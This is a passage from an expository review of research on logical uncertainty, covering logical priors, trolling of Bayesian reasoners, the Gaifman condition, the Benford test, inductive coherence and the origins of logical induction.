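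If neither φ nor its negation has a proof, she can go on pushing φ's probability up and down forever. The method works just as well on sentences that somebody will eventually prove or refute, so the reasoner can be almost certain of a falsehood until someone refutes it. Demski found a similar weakness in reasoners that update on the fact that a sentence is provable instead of on the sentence itself.

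Demski worried less about hostile trolls than about reasoners who troll themselves. A mathematician who dislikes a conjecture may spend years deriving strange consequences from it without ever asking what follows from its negation. Even if all her proofs are correct, she may end up far too confident that the conjecture is false.

A colleague at MIRI suggested to Demski that the real mistake is to ignore where the information comes from. Someone who sees only red balls come out of a ball pit should conclude little about the pit if she knows that a friend is picking out the red ones. Similarly, a reasoner that expected a troll to show it evidence against φ would have little reason to change its mind when the troll did so. Demski did not yet know how to model this. He also hesitated to give up Bayesian updating, because he thought an agent that changed its mathematical beliefs in any other way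 would want to modify itself.

### A prior that resists trolling

Sam Eisenstat soon found starting probabilities that resist trolls, and Demski described them in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). The reasoner imagines that Nature announces true sentences one at a time, drawing each at random from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. If a sentence is propositionally inconsistent with the earlier announcements, Nature redraws. The probability of a sentence φ is the chance that Nature eventually announces it.

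When somebody shows the reasoner a proof of a sentence, the reasoner treats the sentence as Nature's next announcement. It therefore updates on the fact that this sentence came next, which is more information than the fact that it is true. Demski's earlier result does not cover such updates.

As long as the announcements have not settled φ, Nature could announce it next, and the chance of that is at least μ(φ). So P(φ) cannot fall below μ(φ) or, for the same reason, rise above 1 − μ(not φ). In the earlier example, ten misleading implications pushed P(φ) down to 1/1,025. If μ gives φ and its negation a chance of 1/1,000 each, Eisenstat's prior keeps P(φ) between 0.001 and 0.999 even after ten million such implications.

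The probabilities also converge. Some large finite set of sentences contains φ and accounts for nearly all of the probability in μ. There are only finitely many logical relations among these sentences, so after some point the reasoner learns no new ones. A troll can still connect φ to a sentence outside the set, but this hardly changes P(φ), because the reasoner expects Nature to announce φ or its negation long before it announces that sentence. In the limit, P(φ) depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. If it eventually sees every theorem of PA, the limiting probabilities are coherent, even though the reasoner checks only propositional consistency.

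However, the protection is uneven. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, pointed out that the probabilities in μ must add up to 1. Fewer than a thousand sentences can therefore have a probability above 1/1,000 in μ, and only finitely many can be above any given positive threshold. For almost all the rest, a troll may be able to push the prior's probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and back before it settles. The reader found it especially unnatural that the prior protects some sentences and not others when PA contains infinite families of essentially similar sentences, such as the same claim about 1, 2, 3 and so on.

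Another drawback is that the reasoner never learns that it is dealing with a troll. After a million announcements that all seem chosen to discredit φ, it still expects the next one to be a random draw from μ. One commenter called this "a bit cheaty", since the prior prevents trolling by making the reasoner ignore a pattern that any person would see. The limits on P(φ) guarantee stability, but they come from μ, which the designer chose, so they give the reasoner no information about whether φ is true.

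*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* extends the construction beyond propositional consistency. The check for contradictions is a rule for throwing out some sequences of announcements, so a designer can add other rules of this kind. For example, a rule could express trust in a particular program by throwing out sequences that conflict with the program's output. Applying this rule would take little extra computing time.

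### Hacking's weaker rule

Hacking's 1967 proposal demands less than any of these priors. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain, he required P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) only once the reasoner has proved that φ implies ψ, and Demski and Christiano later relaxed the requirement in their own ways. But under Hacking's rule, a reasoner that strongly suspects φ implies ψ but hasn't proved it can still give φ a probability of 0.9 and ψ a probability of 0.1.

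In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) develops Hacking's idea into a fuller theory. A case is "personally possible" for someone if nothing she has seen or worked out rules it out. Her probabilities are rational only if they are a weighted average of the cases that remain, because otherwise someone could offer her a set of bets that loses money in all of those cases. This is much like Gaifman's theorem, with the cases she has not ruled out in place of complete theories.

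Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". Someone who has not yet noticed this faces eight possible cases and may give the three sentences any probabilities, even making C less likely than A. Once she sees what C means, she can rule out four cases, and P(C) must be at least as large as P(A) and P(B) and no larger than their sum. If she then learns that A and B cannot both be true, she can rule out another case, and P(C) must equal P(A) + P(B).

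Pettigrew argues that this permissive theory still makes demands on each person, even though almost any logical truth could be unknown to somebody. For example, he has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he has ruled out every case where this fails and must be certain of it, though a beginner need not be. He also uses Good's theorem about the value of information to judge when people are at fault for not having thought longer.

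But these rules do not always determine what to believe after a discovery. Suppose that A, B and C each have probability 1/2 before the person notices that C means "A or B". If she had spread her probability evenly over the eight combinations of true and false, the discovery leaves four equally likely cases. C is true in three of them, so P(C) rises to 3/4. If she had instead divided her probability equally between the case where all three sentences are true and the case where all three are false, both cases remain possible and P(C) stays at 1/2. Hacking's rule allows either starting point.

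## Which starting probabilities were on offer in 2015, and why did none satisfy?

Under Hacking's rule, two people can make the same logical discovery and draw different conclusions because they started from different probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein's second question was which logical prior a reasoner should choose, meaning the probabilities it gives to sentences before it has proved or refuted anything. They wrote in their agenda that refining a rough version of such a prior captures the whole problem of logical uncertainty in miniature. By 2015 researchers had proposed several priors, but each lacked something people wanted.

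### What people wanted from a prior

Researchers hoped for a logical prior P with six properties:

- P is coherent, so it matches some probability distribution over complete theories.
- P is computably approximable. A program takes any sentence φ and produces estimates P₁(φ), P₂(φ), P₃(φ) and so on, which approach P(φ).
- P gives PA a positive probability. If A₁, A₂, A₃, … are the axioms of PA, then P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) stays above some fixed positive number however large n is.
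- P(φ) > 0 for every consistent sentence φ.
- P favors simple sentences. If |φ| is the number of symbols in φ, then P(φ) ≥ c × 2^(−|φ|) for every consistent φ, where c is some positive constant.
- P supports learning from examples. If φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on all turn out to be true, the probability of "for all n, φ(n)" approaches 1 as the reasoner checks more of them.

No program can compute coherent probabilities over PA, so people settled for approximating them. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts, explains that this requires only a program whose outputs for each sentence converge to that sentence's probability. The program need not give a bound on its error at any step. Its estimate for a sentence may stay at 0.4 for a million steps and then drop to 0 when it finds a refutation.

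Consistent sentences need positive probabilities because Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of 0, however strong the evidence. Peano arithmetic (PA) needs separate treatment because it has infinitely many axioms. Suppose each axiom had a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it. Any finite number of them would have a positive probability together, but for the first hundred it would be about 0.00003, and for all of them it would be 0.

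The condition favoring simple sentences only keeps short sentences from starting out with tiny probabilities. It cannot make them all probable, because "not φ" is only one symbol longer than φ, and their probabilities add up to 1.

The condition on learning looks modest and matches how people think about unproved conjectures, but it caused most of the difficulty. Someone who checks a million even numbers and finds that each is the sum of two primes becomes more confident that the same is true of every even number above 2.

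### A prior that learns every general law

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, mainly wanted a machine to be able to learn from individual cases, confirming general claims such as "all ravens are black". Their construction uses models, which are structures in which every sentence is either true or false. One example is the whole numbers together with a list of which ravens are black. They consider only models in which the language can name any exception to a general claim.

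To build the prior, they list all the sentences that are true in at least one such model and call them χ₁, χ₂, χ₃ and so on. For each χᵢ, they choose one model in which it is true and give that model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12, ...) add up to 1. The probability of a sentence φ is the total weight of the chosen models in which φ is true. For example, χ₃ has probability at least 1/12, because it is true in the model chosen for it.

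This prior satisfies a requirement that Gaifman introduced in 1964, now known as the Gaifman condition:

P(for all n, φ(n)) = the limit of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(N)) as N grows.

Suppose that "for all n, φ(n)" has a probability of 0.1. The claim implies all its instances, so once the reasoner has confirmed the first N of them, the claim's probability is 0.1 divided by the prior probability that those N all hold. Under the Gaifman condition, that prior probability falls toward 0.1 as N grows, so the claim's probability approaches 1. If the prior probability fell only to 0.4, the claim's probability could never exceed 1/4. The extra 0.3 would belong to complete theories that contain every instance φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), and so on, but also contain "not for all n, φ(n)".

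Such theories can be consistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it does not refute the sentence "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1". Yet for each particular number, PA proves that the number does not encode such a proof. Adding the sentence to PA creates no contradiction, since a proof can use only finitely many of these facts.

The Gaifman condition conflicts with giving every consistent sentence a positive probability. A reasoner that accepts PA gives each instance of "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1" probability 1. By the Gaifman condition, the claim that no number encodes such a proof also has probability 1, so its negation has probability 0 even though it is consistent with PA. Hutter and colleagues kept the Gaifman condition and required positive probabilities only for sentences that are true in some model of the kind they considered. They proved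 that a prior can confirm every general claim that holds in some such model exactly when it meets both requirements.

Whether this is a sacrifice depends on what the reasoner is uncertain about. If it wants to know only what PA leaves open, it should treat PA's inconsistency as a serious possibility. If it wants to know what is true of the ordinary whole numbers, it has no reason to consider theories that say each particular number passes a test but also that some number fails it. Soares leaned toward the second question. In a 2015 discussion, he described someone who has one particular model of PA in mind but cannot compute which, and wants to know what prior to use.

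Soares and Fallenstein called the prior of Hutter and colleagues desirable. But its construction starts from a list that no program can produce, and no other method can approximate the prior either.

### Drawing a theory at random

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) starts from a process that a computer can imitate. The process draws a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones. It keeps the sentence if it is consistent with those already kept and discards it otherwise, then repeats these steps forever. P(φ) is the chance that the process eventually keeps φ.

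Suppose, for example, that a language has only four sentences: A, "not A", B and "not B". Suppose also that A implies B, so the process can never keep both A and "not B". A sentence's chance of being drawn halves with each additional symbol, and "not" counts as one symbol, so A and B have a chance of 1/3 each and their negations 1/6 each. The table gives the chance of each outcome, sorted by the sentence drawn first.

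| First draw | A and B both true | Only B true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| not A | 0 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| B | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| not B | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Total | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |

If A comes first, the process must reject "not B" and will eventually keep B. If B comes first, both A and "not A" remain possible, and A is twice as likely to come next. Overall, P(A) is 5/9 and P(B) is 7/9. Both would be 2/3 if A did not imply B, so the implication makes A less probable and B more probable.

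The full process works the same way with infinitely many sentences. A provable sentence never contradicts the sentences already kept, so the process eventually draws and keeps it, which gives it probability 1. For every sentence, the process eventually keeps either it or its negation, so each run produces a complete theory and the prior is coherent. Any consistent sentence could be drawn first, so its probability is at least its chance in a single draw. This satisfies the requirements for both positive probabilities and simplicity.

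No program can carry out the process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski therefore gave an approximation. To estimate P(φ), a program draws sentences until it keeps φ or "not φ", searching for a contradiction for a limited time after each draw. It then records which one it kept, raises the time limit a little and starts over. Its estimate is roughly the fraction of runs that kept φ.

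Suppose that, in the four-sentence example, runs before the thousandth are too short for the program to find that A conflicts with "not B". Those runs keep A about two-thirds of the time, and later runs keep it about five-ninths of the time. After 100,000 runs the estimate is about 0.557, close to the correct 0.556. The estimates always converge, since every contradiction has a proof of finite length, but the program can't determine whether it has found all the contradictions that matter.

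PA has infinitely many axioms, because induction supplies a separate one for every property that the language can express. The simplest solution is to start with all of them in the set. A reasoner that does not assume PA from the start would have to draw infinitely many axioms one by one before drawing anything that contradicts them. Benja Fallenstein, Demski and a colleague fixed this with a modified version, described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, that draws random programs instead of sentences. Each program prints a list of sentences that may go on forever. A short program can print all the axioms of PA, so a single draw can bring in the whole list. If that program is 1,000 bits long, its chance of coming first is about 2^(−1000), which is tiny but positive.

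Sampling programs also made the prior resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that might have produced the data. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that the prior nonetheless predicts ordinary observations less well than Solomonoff induction does, though the argument is a proof sketch with an acknowledged gap.

Jeremy Hahn, who wrote up a MIRI workshop on logical priors, judged Demski's proposal the closest to satisfactory, but it still failed one of the workshop's conditions. Demski himself pointed out that it does not lead to certainty about a general claim, even after arbitrarily many instances have been seen. For example, if the process starts with PA, each instance of "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1" already has probability 1, so checking more instances changes nothing. The process might still draw "PA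 is inconsistent" first, so the probability that PA is consistent stays below 1. Demski thought this fit the meaning of the logic he used but seemed undesirable in other cases.

Demski's approximation can do somewhat better in practice. If a general claim's proof is too long to find, the program treats the claim like an unprovable one and bases its probability on how well it fits the evidence. That probability then tends to rise as the reasoner confirms more instances. Demski could not make this precise without further assumptions about how the approximation works.

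The prior can also depend too much on how a claim is written. Suppose the axioms say that exactly one of ten claims is true and don't otherwise distinguish them. Giving each a probability of 1/10 seems reasonable. But if one claim is much shorter than the rest, the process nearly always settles it first. That claim is twice as likely to come up as its negation, which has one extra symbol, so its probability is about 2/3. The other nine share the rest, about 1/27 each.

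### Starting from the limited reasoner

Hutter's group and Demski first described an ideal prior and then asked whether a program could approach it. Christiano's 2014 MIRI report began with the limited reasoner instead. He wanted a tractable algorithm, one that a computer can run in a reasonable time, and he relaxed the demand for consistency to get it.

Demanding less consistency can save time. A reasoner that checks every way of making 1,000 sentences true or false has 2^1000 cases to consider. If it only checks that the probabilities within each pair of sentences are consistent, it has 499,500 pairs to consider, but it can miss contradictions that involve more than two sentences. For example, it might be certain that A and B have opposite truth values, that B and C do, and that A and C do. Each of these beliefs is consistent on its own, but all three cannot be true because there are only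 two truth values.

Even a representation that gives up some consistency can be enormous. In *On Learning to Prove*, Huang (2019) described the beliefs of a program that learns to find proofs as probabilities spread over every kind of world that sentences of a certain complexity can describe. Equivalent sentences need not have equal probabilities, since the program would already need a way of proving things to recognize that they are equivalent. With a single relation, such as "less than", and sentences about only two objects at a time, there are 2^512 kinds of world, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. Huang therefore presented the idea as a thought experiment and suggested treating similar kinds of world as identical to save space.

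*Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* proposes another prior, in which the reasoner assigns probabilities knowing that an adversary will see them and then choose which complete theory is true. The reasoner picks the probabilities that guarantee it the best score, where the score is higher when true sentences have higher probabilities. For a single undecided sentence, it should choose 1/2, because the adversary could exploit any other number by making the less probable answer true. The proposal's author did not think this prior was nearly as good as either version of Demski's.

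Soares and Fallenstein concluded that neither Demski's prior nor Christiano's was fully satisfactory. They wrote that part of the difficulty was that nobody yet knew which properties a logical prior should have, or which it could have.

### Why learning and approximation conflict

At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Demski proved a theorem that partly showed what was possible. It concerns two kinds of sentence. A Π1 sentence has the form "for all n, φ(n)", where a program can check φ(n) for any particular n. One example is "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A Π2 sentence has the form "for every n there is an m such that φ(n, m)". The claim that there are infinitely many twin primes has this form, because it means that for every n there is a prime m larger than n such that m + 2 is also prime. A single counterexample refutes a Π1 sentence, but checking cases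 can neither prove nor refute the twin prime claim.

Suppose a program's probabilities satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, and its probability for every true Π1 sentence approaches 1. According to the abstract MIRI released in 2014, the program must then give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

A self-referential sentence shows why. The program produces its estimates in stages 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let T be the Π2 sentence "for every k there is a stage after k at which the program gives T a probability below 1/k." T can refer to itself by the same trick that lets a program obtain its own code.

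Suppose that T is false. Then for some k, the program gives T a probability of at least 1/k at every stage after k. Call this claim U. Anyone can check U stage by stage, so it is a Π1 sentence, and it is true, so the program's probability for it approaches 1. But U implies that T is false, so the program's probability for T approaches 0. This contradicts U, under which that probability stays at or above 1/k after stage k. So T is true, and at later and later stages the program's estimates for T fall below 1/10, 1/100 and every other positive number. If they have a limit, it is 0.

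The Gaifman condition would instead give T a probability of 1. For each k, a record of the program's run proves that the right kind of stage exists, so every instance of T has probability 1, and the condition then requires the same of T. A coherent prior therefore cannot both satisfy the Gaifman condition and be computably approximable, which is why no program can approximate the prior of Hutter and colleagues.

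Asking only for certainty about true Π1 sentences does not avoid the problem. T is true and therefore consistent, so giving it a probability of 0 would violate the requirement that consistent sentences have positive probabilities. Anyone who wants a program to approximate the prior must accept that it will not learn some true general claims. The proof uses a sentence constructed to cause this failure, so the limit may not affect claims that mathematicians care about.

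### Judging the whole procedure

When MIRI announced its logical uncertainty paper in 2015, one reader questioned whether these requirements were the right tests. A real agent uses only an approximation of the ideal prior. That approximation changes as the agent spends more time on deduction, and it may lack some of the ideal prior's properties. The reader therefore thought researchers should apply their requirements to the entire procedure for assigning probabilities, including how it updates. Soares agreed. He saw the requirements as a litmus test for whether an idea was worth pursuing, and expected that researchers would have to develop together a prior and an algorithm for approximating it.

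Later work supports the reader's objection. *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains that Eisenstat's prior uses Demski's random process with a weaker consistency check. The prior avoids the result in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* because the reasoner updates on different evidence, and a list of requirements for priors would not have led anyone to that change.

### How close a program can get

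Philosophers have run into the same limits while studying scientific reasoning. Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic, a system for judging how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities accessible enough for a learning machine to use. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examined how far these two requirements conflict once the language includes arithmetic.

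They proved that a reasoner that is certain of PA's theorems and satisfies the Gaifman condition has no uncertainty about arithmetic, because it must give every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0. The proof starts with sentences that PA can settle by checking cases. The Gaifman condition then fixes the probabilities of general claims about those cases, then of claims that combine "for every" and "there is", and so on for sentences of any complexity. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true arithmetic sentences. So no such formula can define this prior, and therefore no program can approximate it.

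Dropping the Gaifman condition and requiring only coherence over PA makes approximation possible again. Mercier and colleagues construct a complete theory by going through all sentences in order and adding each one unless the theory so far refutes it, in which case they add its negation. A program can approximate this by adding sentences provisionally and revising them when it finds a refutation. A single theory gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1, which leaves nothing to learn, so they average several theories that disagree about observable facts. Demski's 2012 prior was already both coherent and approximable, but the 2026 paper also proves that one cannot do much better.

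A more useful program would produce estimates that only ever rise, so that an estimate of 0.3 would mean the probability is at least 0.3. Mercier and colleagues show that no coherent prior over PA allows this, or allows estimates that only fall. A program with rising estimates for every sentence would have them for both φ and "not φ". Suppose they had reached 0.3 for φ and 0.6 for "not φ". Since the two probabilities add up to 1, P(φ) would have to lie between 0.3 and 0.4. By running longer, the program could narrow this range as far as needed, and so compute P(φ) to any accuracy. It could then separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which is impossible.

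In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein counted computable approximability as a success. Mercier and colleagues consider it almost worthless to finite beings, because nobody can know how far an estimate is from its limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on methods guaranteed to work only in the long run, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates improve.

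This criticism applies to a fixed prior that already respects every theorem of PA. It does not rule out probabilities that a program can compute at each stage and that become coherent only in the limit, like those of the 2016 logical inductors. Mercier and colleagues suggest weakening the consistency requirement. A reasoner might have to accept B only after learning both A and "A implies B", which is essentially the condition Garber imposed in 1983.

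## How should a reasoner guess before it has time to prove?

A program that approximates a coherent prior may not give sensible probabilities for a digit of pi until it has computed the digit, which is too late for an agent with a deadline. In 2015 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed judging reasoners by how well they guess answers they have not yet had time to compute.

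MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes Garrabrant's explanation. Earlier approaches gave the reasoner a limited kind of logical omniscience, for example by confining it to a finite set of sentences and assuming that it reasoned perfectly about those. This made its behavior predictable enough for researchers to prove theorems about it. Garrabrant's alternative was to let a program run forever and ask whether its guesses eventually become good. Any program that searches through all proofs eventually settles every sentence that has a proof or a refutation, so the questions have to get harder as the program gets more time. He suggested asking about digits of pi at positions that grow too fast for the program to keep up. If the program guesses well, its probability that the digit is a 5 should approach 1/10 over the whole series, though no single answer can show this.

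Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, call this approach asymptotic logical uncertainty. Earlier work followed the probability of one sentence over time. In this approach, a program assigns each sentence a probability once, under a time limit, and researchers follow its answers along a series of sentences. If 25 percent of the claims in a class have been true, a quick guess about another claim in that class should be close to 0.25. A program can fail to do this and still converge to the right answer on each question.

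### The Benford test

According to Benford's law, the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30.1 percent of them start with 1 and less than 5 percent start with 9. Powers of 3 provably follow the law. The base-10 logarithm of 3^k is k times 0.4771..., and 3^k starts with 1 when the part after the decimal point is below log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. As k grows, those decimal parts spread evenly between 0 and 1.

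The Benford test uses powers of 3 that soon become too large to compute. The first is 3^3 = 27, and the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), with that many threes. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit. A program passes the test if the probability it assigns to "the first digit of the nth number is a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

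Nobody has proved that these particular numbers follow Benford's law, but the test would work equally well with any similar sequence that does. A bigger problem is that a program can pass by printing 0.30103 every time. The general version of the test therefore requires a program to find the right probability for every sequence of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin.

Having the right frequency is not enough to look like a coin. The last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the order 3, 9, 7, 1, so "3^k ends in 1" is true for a quarter of all k. But 1/4 is a poor guess, since the claim is true exactly when k is a multiple of 4. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence an irreducible pattern if it has no such shortcut. Every sentence in the sequence must be provable or refutable, and a program must be able to recognize within the time limit which sentences belong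 to it. Now take any program, k bits long, that picks out some of these sentences within the limit, and let r be the fraction of true sentences among the first m it picks. The pattern is irreducible with probability p if, for some constant c, every such program and every m from 3 up satisfy

|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m.

The right-hand side shrinks about as slowly as chance deviations in coin tosses. Leaving out c and k, it is about 0.015 for 10,000 sentences and 0.0016 for a million. Longer programs get more leeway because there are more of them, and some will make a lucky selection. In the paper's first version, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proved that the tosses of a real biased coin satisfy this condition with probability 1. The sentences "3^k ends in 1" do not satisfy it, because a short program can pick the multiples of 4, which makes r equal to 1 however large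 m is.

### Finding the right comparison class

An insurer who has to price a policy for a 19-year-old violinist can look up the accident rates of 19-year-olds, of violinists, or of everyone. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues faces the same choice. For sentence number N, it considers the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. To judge a candidate P, it uses pairs of short programs, X and Y. X defines a class that contains the sentence, and Y defines another class that contains it, which serves as a test of the first. The algorithm searches for proofs and refutations of earlier sentences that belong to both classes, and finds that a fraction F of the first Q are true. The penalty for P is then the larger of two numbers:

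- the length of X in bits
- |F − P| × √Q / (length of Y × √(log log Q)), which measures how far F is from P compared with what chance would explain.

For each P and Y, the algorithm finds the X that gives the smallest penalty. It then scores each P by the largest of these penalties across all Y, and outputs the P with the lowest score.

Suppose the sentence comes from the Benford test and P is 0.5. Let Y pick out the Benford sentences. If they form an irreducible pattern, about 30 percent of the sentences that both programs pick are true, whatever short program X is. With 10,000 such sentences, the gap of 0.2 is about 13 times the 0.015 that chance would explain, before adjusting for the length of Y. With a million, the gap is more than 120 times what chance would explain, and the penalty grows without limit as the number of sentences increases. For P = 0.301, let X pick out the Benford sentences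 instead. No Y picks out a group among them whose frequency is too far from 0.301, so the penalty stays below a fixed bound. Garrabrant and colleagues use this argument to prove that the algorithm's answers converge to p on every irreducible pattern with probability p.

The theorem covers any mathematical subject that set theory can express, and the algorithm does not need to be told which patterns exist. But the theorem guarantees only what happens in the limit. If the time limit for sentence N is T, the algorithm takes about T × N⁴ × log T steps, and a physical computer could probably learn the first digits of only two of the test's numbers. The paper does not present the algorithm as practical or try to make its answers satisfy the probability axioms. For a sentence φ that is neither provable nor refutable, it leaves open whether the algorithm's answers to "φ", "not not φ", "not not not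 not φ" and so on converge.

### Why weighting programs by their record fails

A more obvious method adapts Solomonoff induction. The reasoner samples programs at random, favoring short ones, until it finds one that quickly reproduces all the answers computed so far. It then uses that program's answer to the new question. The programs can use randomness, so their answers can express probabilities.

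*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* explains why this looked promising. If a program guesses badly on Benford sentences, one can add an instruction to answer "true" to them with probability 0.301. The instruction lengthens the program by a fixed amount, which lowers its chance of being drawn by a fixed factor. The new program's advantage on Benford sentences keeps growing, so it should eventually outweigh that reduction.

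But a program survives only if all its answers are right, which rewards the wrong behavior. Let A and B be Benford sentences about two different numbers, and let C be "A is true if and only if B is true". The reasoner has to answer C first, when it cannot compute any of the three. Both A and B are true with probability 0.3² = 0.09 and both are false with probability 0.7² = 0.49, so C should get about 0.58. Suppose that by the time B comes up, the reasoner has computed that A is true but still cannot compute B or C. It now knows that B and C are either both true or both false. The table compares the chances that two kinds of program answer both B and C correctly.

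| | Guesses B separately, with probability 0.30 | Repeats its answer to C |
|---|---|---|
| B and C are true | 0.58 × 0.30 = 0.17 | 0.58 |
| B and C are false | 0.42 × 0.70 = 0.29 | 0.42 |

Repeating the earlier answer is better in both cases. After many such triples, nearly all surviving programs repeat it, so when A is true they answer "true" to B with probability 0.58. When A is false, they give the opposite of their answer to C, so the probability is 0.42. The right probability is 0.30 whether A is true or false, because learning A reveals nothing about B. The draft *Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction* describes these programs as having an incentive to "double down on past mistakes".

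In the comments, a reader objected that a program might avoid the error on B by adjusting its earlier guess about C. Garrabrant replied that wrong probabilities for C would be just as bad. He acknowledged that he had shown the failure only for specially chosen sets of sentences and had not proved that the method fails when it must answer all sentences.

The trouble arises because the reasoner has to answer B before C is settled. *Bounded Solomonoff Induction: Three Difficulty Settings* describes the problem as almost completely solved if the reasoner can compute every earlier answer before making its next guess. That condition is rarely realistic, since people most want predictions about computations much larger than any they have finished.

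Delay also makes it hard to tell good forecasters from reckless ones. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows this with fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and learn how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. They are scored by squared error. A sensible forecaster, who always gives heads a probability of 0.5, loses 1/4 point per prediction. A gambler, who always gives heads a probability of 1, loses nothing on heads and a full point on tails. After five coins, or 11,111 predictions, the sensible forecaster has lost about 2,778 points. The gambler has lost at most 1,111 if the fifth coin landed heads, and at least 10,000 if it landed tails. The lead can therefore keep switching forever, so comparing total scores never shows who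 is better.

The EvOp algorithm compares two forecasters only on selected predictions where they disagree, each made after the result of the previous one came in. At most one prediction per coin then counts, so a long run on a single coin no longer helps the gambler. If at least one of EvOp's forecasters makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence, EvOp converges to those predictions on that subsequence. If none does, EvOp offers no guarantee, and even when it converges, it may take extremely long.

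### Respecting relations between unsettled claims

Frequencies are only part of what a person uses to guess. Someone who knows that a program will print a single whole number also knows that "it prints an odd number" and "it prints an even number" cannot both be true. Her probabilities for the two claims should add up to 1 before anyone runs the program. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, turned this into a requirement on a program that revises its probabilities in stages. Let Pₙ(φ) be its probability for φ at stage n. The program is inductively coherent if:

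- Pₙ of a contradiction approaches 0.
- Pₙ(φₙ) converges whenever each sentence in the sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … provably implies the next.
- Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 1 whenever, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

The second and third conditions apply to sequences for which some program can produce the nth sentence in a time bounded by a fixed power of n. The proofs that relate the sentences may be vastly longer.

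The third condition also covers larger groups of claims. Suppose that the nth program in some list will print exactly one of the words "north", "south", "east" and "west". Exactly one claim in each of these three groups is true, so at late stages each sum is close to 1:

- P(north) + P(south) + P(east or west)
- P(east) + P(west) + P(neither east nor west)
- P(east or west) + P(neither east nor west).

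The last group has only two claims, but a contradiction can serve as the third. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the last leaves P(north) + P(south) + P(east) + P(west), so that sum must also be close to 1. The same method works for any fixed number of claims, such as the ten possible values of the 10^n-th digit of pi.

An inductively coherent program also assigns probabilities that approach 1 along any sequence of theorems that a fast method can list. One such sequence consists of the sentences "no proof of a contradiction in PA has n symbols or fewer" for increasing n, each of which PA proves. The probabilities for each fixed sentence converge over successive stages, and the limits are coherent. However, these guarantees are stated in terms of stages, and a single stage may take exponential time or longer.

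To show that such a program exists, Garrabrant and colleagues adapted the version of Demski's random process that draws programs instead of sentences, with 2^n draws at stage n. Suppose a short program lists an infinite series of theorems. At a late enough stage, the draws almost certainly include this program, and the process accepts all the theorems it has printed so far as a group, including some whose proofs nobody has found. A list drawn earlier could block these theorems only if it contradicted the axioms, and longer searches eventually find such contradictions.

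### Two solutions that did not fit together

In 2016 MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presented inductive coherence as a solution to one half of the problem, recognizing logical relations, and EvOp as a solution to the other, recognizing frequencies. MIRI had achieved each separately but found it "difficult to get both at once", and neither method seemed to help with the other's half.

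A distant digit of pi shows the difficulty. Inductive coherence makes the probabilities of its ten possible values add up to 1, but it allows 0.91 for 7 and 0.01 for each of the others. Counting digits gives each value 0.1, which is better. Now suppose somebody proves that the digit is odd without computing it. The five odd values should then share all the probability, but each still belongs to a class of claims that are true 10 percent of the time, so counting gives them a total of only 0.5. A narrower class, of digits proved odd without being computed, may contain only this one, which leaves nothing to count. Inductive coherence would restore the total to 1, but it allows 0.96 for one odd value and 0.01 for each of the other four just as it allows 0.2 for each.

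Requiring claims to be consistent with each other can also make the frequencies less accurate, as it did when programs had to get both B and C right. MIRI left open whether one algorithm could have both properties. In September 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues found one that did, which they called logical induction.

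## What did logical induction achieve, and what did it leave undone?

Logical induction covers both logical relations and frequencies with a single requirement about betting. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. If it gives "this program prints 1" a probability of 0.7, anyone may buy a share from it or sell it one for 70 cents. The requirement is that no betting strategy that can be computed quickly can make unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount.

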